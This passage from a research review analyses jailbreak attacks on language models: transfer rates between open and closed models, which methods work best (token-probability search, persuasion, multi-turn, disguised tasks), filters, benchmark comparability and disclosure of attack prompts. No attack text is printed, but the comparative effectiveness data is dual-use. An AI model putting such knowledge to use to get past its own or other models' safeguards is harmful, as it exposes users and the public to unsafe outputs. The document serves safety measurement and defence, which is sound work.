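Xu and colleagues compared 13 attack methods in May 2026. They prepared prompts on four source models, including two large systems (Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3), and sent them to three open target models. Average success on the targets ranged from 3.73% for a cipher to 43.42% for a search guided by token probabilities. Persuasion averaged 35.83%, and an attack that spreads the request over several turns averaged 30.59%.

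The concentration index is calculated from attacks applied directly to each model, and it equals 0.1 when success is spread evenly over ten models. It may therefore not match the transfer results, and in this case it didn't. The method with the highest average transfer had an index of 0.16, and none of the 13 methods had a higher one. It succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests to six models and on at most 5% of requests to the other four. The multi-turn attack had an index of 0.11, with success rates from 25% to 79.5%.

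All four models that resisted the token-probability search were closed: o1-mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. The same kind of attack succeeded 95% of the time on the only other closed model in the comparison, the much older GPT-3.5. The transfer test had only open models as its three targets, so its 43% average is a poor guide to how often such prompts would succeed on a newer commercial system.

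The change since 2023 varies by technique. One method that disguises the request as a different task still succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 and 68.5% of those to o1-mini when the researchers applied it to those models directly. Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer of such methods to tendencies that language models share, such as continuing a text in the way it began.

### From large models to small ones

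Cai and colleagues tested how well about 30,000 prompts transferred from their three large models to the six small ones, collecting more than four million answers from the small models. Transfer varied with both the small model and the method used to produce the prompts.

Uneven transfer was good enough for a filter that judges a prompt by small models' draft answers. When the small models received harmless problem-solving prompts, almost none of their answers were unsafe, whereas jailbreak prompts often produced at least a few unsafe answers out of 20. The filter could therefore treat even a small share of unsafe drafts as a warning. Compared with an existing filter that read only the prompt, it reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% on average, while both accepted 98% of harmless prompts. The reduction was 57% for gradient-based strings but only about 8% for an attack that writes more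 natural text.

The comparison with harmless prompts doesn't isolate transfer, because very small models may also give unsafe answers to plain harmful requests. If so, the drafts reflect the subject of a prompt rather than a weakness that the small and large models share. That would still be useful to a filter, but it would be weaker evidence that jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones.

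### Predicting weakness from ordinary answers

Angell and colleagues' similarity measure requires access to the internals of both models, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured similarity using only the models' answers. They put the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, converted the answers into numbers that reflect their meaning, and placed models that answered alike close together. They predicted a model's attack success rate from the rates of its neighbours.

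The tests used 79 of the models, divided at random 200 times into 50 to learn from and 29 to predict. With only five prompts per new model, combining this prediction with the model's own results was more accurate than assuming the model would match others from the same provider. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the combined method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect identification 1.

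Helm and colleagues found that harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that models that are more similar on harmless instructions tend to share weaknesses. But Helm and colleagues predicted how often a model would fail overall, not whether it would fail on the same prompts as its neighbours. Two models can each comply with 30% of a set of attacks even if no attack succeeds on both.

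One study tested whether defences transfer between models. It optimised protective text on a few models, then gave each remaining model the text made for one of them. Choosing the text based on how similar the two models' answers were worked 4.1% better than choosing text made for a model from the same provider. The provider is therefore an imperfect guide to which models behave alike, which is a reason for caution in transfer studies that group models by developer.

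### Why some attacks transfer

Researchers have proposed shared representations, shared gaps in safety training and overfitting to the source model as explanations for these results. None of them accounts for all the results.

If two models represent prompts in the same way, a prompt that misleads one should mislead the other. The highly similar pairs in the study by Angell and colleagues fit this account, as do the near copies in the image experiments. The experiment by Chang and colleagues also fits it, because reliable prompts transferred more often between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs. All their models had learned from the same safety examples, so differences in safety data can't explain that gap.

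Some dissimilar pairs of models also showed strong transfer, which needs another explanation. The prompts themselves could account for part of it. A garbled prompt fails on every model and a mild request succeeds on most, so results on one model would help predict results on another even if the models had nothing in common internally.

Similarity also can't explain why transfer works better in one direction. The measure gives the same value whichever model is the source, but strings transferred more easily from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 than in the reverse direction. Some of the methods that Xu and colleagues tested also succeeded more often on the target models than on the source models. These results fit better with differences in safety training.

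Two developers may have neglected the same kind of input, a failure that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation. An attack using that input would then work on both models, even if their internals differed. The results of Meade and colleagues support an important role for training, because the method of safety training distinguished resistant models from vulnerable ones better than model family did. However, the comparison wasn't controlled, since the models also differed in base model and in the amount of safety data.

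Angell and colleagues argue that gaps in safety training can't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer, since they could predict transfer just from how similarly models represent harmless prompts. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because models that represent harmless text similarly often come from the same developer and may have had the same safety training. The paper's experiment on models from different families is stronger evidence.

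An attack overfits when it depends on peculiarities of the source models it was developed on. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this when they searched for an attack string using four open models. The string's success on commercial models rose during the first half of the search, then began to fall, even though its fit to the source models kept improving slightly. This explains why the string that works best on the source models may not work best on other models.

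Overfitting explains the image results less well. Fitting an image to eight models should make it depend less on any one of them, yet those images worked on no model outside the group. Gupta and colleagues' explanation, that each model converts images differently, fits that result better. Overfitting also doesn't explain the results for preference-trained models in Meade and colleagues' study, where the strings often failed on the same models used to create them.

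The evidence best fits two separate influences: a target's safety training largely determines how often attacks succeed on it, and its resemblance to the source model helps determine which attacks succeed. To test this, researchers could give one base model several kinds of safety training, give several base models the same safety training, and measure transfer in every direction. Chang and colleagues have done something close to the comparison across base models, but only with one-billion-parameter models.

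### Current closed models

Timm and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on leading commercial models, which they tested in July 2026. They ran the same 500 expert-chosen attacks on every model, without fitting the attacks to any of them, so their counts give some information about shared weaknesses. They did not develop attacks on one model and then try them on another.

Of the 500 attacks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have been universal on both models, though not necessarily in the same domain. An attack chosen at random from the 231 on Gemini therefore had at least a 50% chance of also being universal on Grok.

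The number of attacks that worked on both Grok and Gemini could be anywhere from 116 to 231. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect about 178 attacks to work on both, because so many worked on each. An overlap of 116 is therefore not evidence that the two models are especially similar.

Timm and colleagues also compared success rates with and without particular techniques. Some techniques raised success consistently across models and domains, while others helped only in some cases. They show this only for models on which they had found universal jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether the broadly useful techniques work at all on better-defended models. The expert also chose which techniques to combine, so a technique may have looked effective partly because of the others usually used with it.

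A weakness can also disappear between versions of a model. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version had as many or more in every other domain. Because the number fell only for biology, a safeguard built for that subject seems a more likely cause than a general change in how the model represents text.

These tests cover only fixed attacks, so they don't show how often prompts optimised on an open model would succeed on a current closed one. Zou and colleagues studied this question using 2023 models.

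### From open models to deployed systems

Most transfer experiments send prompts to an open model with no filter around it, so their success rates do not estimate success on a filtered product, even one that contains a very similar model.

A filter can also change which attacks transfer best. Xu and colleagues measured how much an open filter, LlamaGuard, reduced the success of attacks applied directly to two open models. The table shows those reductions alongside the average transfer rates from their other experiment.

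| Kind of attack | Average success on open targets after transfer | Reduction by the filter, Mistral model | Reduction by the filter, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by token probabilities | 43.4% | 99% | 100% |
| Persuasion | 35.8% | 33% | 36% |
| Request disguised as another task | 32.3% | 59% | 27% |
| Request spread over several turns | 30.6% | 21% | 52% |
| Cipher | 3.7% | 90% | 22% |

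If LlamaGuard worked equally well on transferred prompts, the success rate of the token-probability search would fall from 43.4% to less than 1%, and that of persuasion from 35.8% to about 23%. The token-probability search, which transfers best between unfiltered models, would then be one of the least useful attacks against a filtered system. These estimates are only illustrative, because the reductions come from different models and a commercial filter may behave differently from LlamaGuard.

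Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on safeguards outside the model, which they can inspect and update separately. The argument is reasonable, since an external filter may not share the weaknesses of the model it protects. But their experiments included no such filters, so they provide evidence of the problem but not of how well this remedy works. A filter is usually a trained model too, so attacks might transfer from open filters to closed ones.

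If a prompt made on an open model produces a harmful answer from a commercial product, it got past every layer of defense that was active that day. An outsider learns less about transfer from a failure, which suggests that the two models have different weaknesses only if the product's model resisted the prompt without help from a filter or a patch.

The provider can test whether the model itself resisted by sending it the same prompts with the filters switched off. Unlike outsiders, it can also compare the model's internal representations with those of public models to identify the open models on which an attacker would be most likely to develop a successful attack. Low similarity to every open model would be only slightly reassuring, because many dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

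## Reporting a study so that others can check it

People use success rates to compare one model with another, a new attack with an old one, or this year's test with last year's. These comparisons are sound only if the reports show what each rate estimates and how well. Readers can rarely work this out themselves when a report omits it.

### When two success rates can be compared

If one attack succeeded on 65% of requests and another on 40%, the first did better in that experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive claim. An inferential claim extends the result to requests outside the experiment. An evaluative claim, such as "this model is safer", also assumes that the success rate captures what people mean by safer. Papers routinely make evaluative claims, but the percentages alone support only the descriptive claim.

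Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify a comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities, α₁ and α₂, are quantities it makes sense to compare. Measurement validity means that each published rate is a good estimate of its own α. The difference between two published rates has a part for each condition:

ASR₁ − ASR₂ = (α₁ − α₂) + (e₁ − e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two measurements. Without coherence, α₁ − α₂ doesn't answer the reader's question. Without validity, the errors may be as large as the difference itself.

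Two accurate tests of the same model can give results that aren't comparable. Cisco tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with multi-turn conversations. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with single messages and 73.35% of the time in conversations, while the success rate against Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models. Comparing one model's single-message rate with another's multi-turn rate is therefore a poor way to judge which is safer.

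Success rates from two studies may not be comparable even if both used the same judge. The slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* cite two attacks with published rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. GPT-4 judged both, but the papers used different requests, target models and procedures, so the difference doesn't show which attack is stronger. Hong and colleagues found that the same judge can also rate identical answers differently, depending on how researchers describe the requested behaviour to it. Researchers should therefore report which model judged the answers and what they showed it.

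Researchers usually can't repair these problems afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Recalculating a rate in a different way requires a record of every response. The existing records were not detailed enough, so the group had to run new experiments.

### Two releases of the MLCommons benchmark

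*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presented version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and reported an average resilience gap of 19.8 percentage points for text models. The average fell to 7.57 points in version 1.0, but this doesn't show that models became safer, because nearly everything else in the test changed too.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to plain requests | 20.1% | 11.1% |
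| Unsafe responses under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Models | 39 open-weight models, unnamed | 8 open-weight models, named |
| Base requests | 1,200 in 12 types of harm | 264 in 11 types of harm |
| Attacks | At least 19, undisclosed | 11 analysed, undisclosed |
| Standard for a violation | AILuminate 1.0 | AILuminate 1.4 |
| Judge | One model with written instructions | Several models working in stages |

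The two averages estimate different quantities because the success criteria, requests and attacks all differ. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as direct evidence of safer models.

The mix of models could account for the whole fall. In version 1.0, the gap averaged about 21 points for smaller models and close to zero for larger ones, so if only one model in eighteen had been large, the overall gap would have been 19.8 points. Goel and colleagues did not name their models, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 39 were large.

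The average also depends on the mix of attacks. Each attack has equal weight, and Goel and colleagues point out that including weak attacks dilutes the effect of strong ones. Version 1.0 dropped specialised advice from the types of harm, but this explains almost none of the difference between the versions, because removing that category from the version 0.5 results changes the average by less than 0.1 points.

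The results for separate types of harm don't look like a general improvement either. The gap for hate fell from 25.7 points in version 0.5, where it was the largest, to 4.1 in version 1.0, where it was one of the smaller ones. The gap for violent crimes fell only from 19.3 points to 15.1.

The version 0.5 judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses in calibration, yet it marked only 20.1% of responses to plain requests as unsafe in the benchmark, so its calibration error rates can't apply to those responses. The version 1.0 judge has the same inconsistency. Without reliable error rates for both judges, nobody can compare the two gaps on a common scale.

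Some of the fall may still be due to newer models being more resistant. MLCommons could test this by running a sample of the 39 earlier models through version 1.0. If their average gap stayed near 20 points, the newer models would probably be more resistant. If it dropped to around 8, the change in the test would be the more likely explanation. Comparing grades from the two releases would not help, because each release grades models against its own reference model.

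### Rebuilding published attacks

Reproduction tests whether another team can get a published result. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 published attacks and tested each with the same requests, target model and, where feasible, judge as the original paper. If a paper reported several settings, the study used the one with the most recent GPT model in the paper's main results.

Fourteen of the rebuilt attacks had higher success rates than the originals, fourteen had lower rates and two had the same rate. The paper's text counts the two ties as higher, giving 16 higher and 14 lower. The average difference was +0.26 percentage points, but increases and decreases cancel out in that figure. The average absolute difference was about six points.

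| Rebuilt rate compared with published rate | Attacks |
|---|---|
| More than 10 points higher | 4 |
| Within 10 points | 24 |
| More than 10 points lower | 2 |

Chance could explain many of the smaller differences in success rate. If 80% of 50 requests succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

The procedure also favoured higher rates. The team reworked an attack only if it fell more than ten points short of the published rate, and kept the new version only if it did at least as well as the old one. Reworking reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without this step, the average for all 30 would still have been close to the published rates, at roughly 1.5 points below. The team did not revisit attacks whose rates came out far too high. The most extreme of these was 20 points above the published rate, partly because the team had made the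 attack more reliable than the original.

The team's rebuilt attacks succeeded more often when it had the original code. The eight attacks rebuilt from a paper's text alone averaged 4.5 percentage points below their published success rates, while the 22 with usable code averaged 2.0 points above. The team also built five attacks both ways. Their average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack, the code added 48.6 points. The five included the attacks with the largest gains in the main comparison, so the average effect of having code is probably smaller than 20 points. The papers often left out default values, formatting and rules for retrying, which can determine whether an attack works.

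Overall, the results support the published rates for the original settings. They don't show that the original judges classified responses correctly, since a second team that uses the same judge repeats its mistakes.

### Why MLCommons got different rates

Maple and colleagues don't say how many published success rates they failed to reproduce or how large the differences were. They mention that definitions of success, judges, settings and the models tested all varied. Some of the attacks were several years old, and their inventors had tested them on models that may have been easier to jailbreak. Others had been fitted to one model and did not transfer well to other models.

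This is compatible with the *Jailbreak Foundry* results because a faithful copy of an attack can match its published rate on the original target and still fail on a newer one. *Jailbreak Foundry* kept the original conditions and checked whether it could reproduce the published rate, while MLCommons used its own models, requests and judge, and so measured how well the attacks worked under new conditions.

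*Jailbreak Foundry* shows how much the target model matters in a further experiment that ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, with the same set of requests and the same judge.

| Target model | Average success rate of the 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.1% |

Most of the original papers reported results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. MLCommons tested the same attacks on GPT-OSS 120B, where they rarely worked. Success rates for individual attacks varied even more than the averages. One attack with a published success rate of 92% succeeded on every request to one model and on none to another.

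Hong and colleagues found that when categories of attack are compared by their averages, leaving out a single method can reverse the apparent advantage of one category over another. Readers cannot check for this when a report gives only category averages, as the MLCommons report does.

Mistakes in rebuilding an attack would also lower its success rate, and the experiment with and without code shows that small omissions can have large effects. Outsiders can't rule out such mistakes in the MLCommons attacks because MLCommons has not published its code.

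### What to publish and what to hold back

JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, requires researchers who submit results to publish their attack artifacts, including the prompts, so that others can repeat the test. Hong and colleagues similarly released more than 445,000 jailbreak prompts, along with 166,200 records of how models responded to harmful requests. Each record includes the model's answer, the settings, the number of queries and the judge's verdict, so another team can apply a different judge to the same answers without rerunning the attacks.

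Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues could identify the harmless questions among an earlier study's requests only because those requests were public.

Open release gives would-be attackers material they can use without skill or effort. The *Jailbreak Foundry* paper acknowledges that making known attacks easier to reproduce may also make misuse easier. Developers can also train their models on published prompts or tune them to satisfy a published judge, which raises scores without making the models more resistant to other attacks. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, an assessment that found that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately for this reason.

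Publishing prompts doesn't guarantee that others can repeat a test. If a provider has blocked the published wording, a second team could get a much lower success rate even if the first team measured correctly. Published prompts are therefore most useful for checking results on downloaded open-weight models, where misuse of the prompts is also hardest to stop.

MLCommons treats every decision to publish as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm. It has published the following for version 1.0:

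- an overall grade and resilience gap for each model
- results for each type of harm and category of attack, averaged over all models
- the scoring rules and the judge's overall error rates

It withholds the transformed prompts, the code, the identities of the attacks, and the judge's component models and instructions. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the retained evidence under controlled conditions.

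Withholding the attacks denies attackers a ready-made implementation and a list of which ones still work, but it doesn't keep the techniques secret, because all the attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to find, rebuild and test the same techniques. Withholding the attacks also protects the test from developers who might train on it, and this benefit doesn't depend on the techniques being secret.

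MLCommons also withholds each model's results for separate types of harm, partly because it requires margins of error for such sensitive results. Version 1.0 can't supply these, given its small samples and uncertain judge. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish more than averages over all models. It plans to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation in future releases, because child-safety experts advised that they would help organisations that respond to abuse.

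Under this policy, most readers can't check whether the transformed prompts kept their original goals or whether the attacks were built correctly, so they have to trust MLCommons. Outside scrutiny so far has included a review of the attack implementations by one member organisation. This helps, but a member is not fully independent of the consortium.

FAR.AI redacted details of successful jailbreaks from the report by Timm and colleagues. Before publication, it sent the full version to leading AI companies so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It also offers the full version to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, who must state their intended use. More people can therefore examine the evidence than if one organisation reviewed it, but FAR.AI decides who qualifies, and might exclude an unaffiliated researcher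 with good reason to doubt the results. The original result also becomes harder to repeat when companies patch the reported attacks.

Software security handles such cases through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and waits, typically 30 to 90 days, before publishing. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems. For version 1.0, MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice. A waiting period protects people less when the model is open-weight, because a later fix doesn't reach existing copies. Maple and colleagues add that a benchmark compares systems publicly instead of reporting a single flaw, so it needs evidence that others can examine even after a vendor has fixed the problem.

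Some measures reduce the conflict between openness and safety. Researchers can replace the prompts in each release, so that training on the old ones gives less advantage. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A later reviewer could use the hashes to confirm that the files are the ones used in the study. Goel and colleagues include a registry of hashes among the records auditors should receive.

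Much of what readers need to check a study, such as test dates, numbers of attempts and the judge's errors on each model, reveals little about how to carry out an attack. A team could also publish the verdict on every response, with code numbers in place of the requests and attacks, unless the pattern of successes would help an attacker choose a target.

### A reporting form

The form below covers the main choices in a jailbreak study, filled in for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. "Withheld" marks information MLCommons has deliberately kept back, and "Missing" marks information its report doesn't give.

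| Item | Entry for MLCommons 1.0 |
|---|---|
| **Access** | |
| Target models | Eight named open-weight models, run through a hosting service |
| Test dates | Missing |
| What the attacker sees and controls | Sees one response; controls one text prompt |
| System prompt, temperature and length limit | The same for plain and transformed requests; values missing |
| Filters outside the model | Missing |
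| **Effort** | |
| Attempts | One response to each transformed prompt |
| Adaptation | None to the target's answers during the test; settings chosen beforehand on three development models |
| Computing and staff time | Missing |
| **Transformation** | |
| Base requests | 264, chosen from about 12,000 by a published procedure |
| Attacks | Twelve, in eight categories; eleven analysed; identities withheld |
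| Check that the goal stayed the same | Team replaced invalid prompts; number replaced missing |
| Result without an attack | 11.08% of responses unsafe |
| **Judge** | |
| Success criteria | Published scoring rules |
| Judge | Several models in stages; identities and instructions withheld |
| Judge errors | Missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones; errors for each model and attack missing |
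| Result under attack | 18.65% of responses unsafe; number of responses and margin of error missing |
| **Transfer** | |
| Models used to make or select attacks | Three development models named; full list of prompt-writing models missing |
| Overlap with targets | One Qwen2.5 model, found after the test and reported |
| Success on the source models | Missing |
| **Disclosure** | |
| Prompts and code | Withheld, to limit misuse and training to the test |
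| Results for each model by harm or attack category | Withheld until MLCommons can give margins of error |
| Who can check the evidence | Authorised auditors and researchers; one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations |
| Notice to developers | 14 days |

MLCommons could easily supply several of the missing entries. It says that it recorded the test dates and model settings, and publishing them would help an attacker little. The missing source results limit readers more, because without them nobody outside MLCommons can calculate how much less often the attacks succeeded on the targets than on the development models. The benchmark therefore provides no transfer rate.
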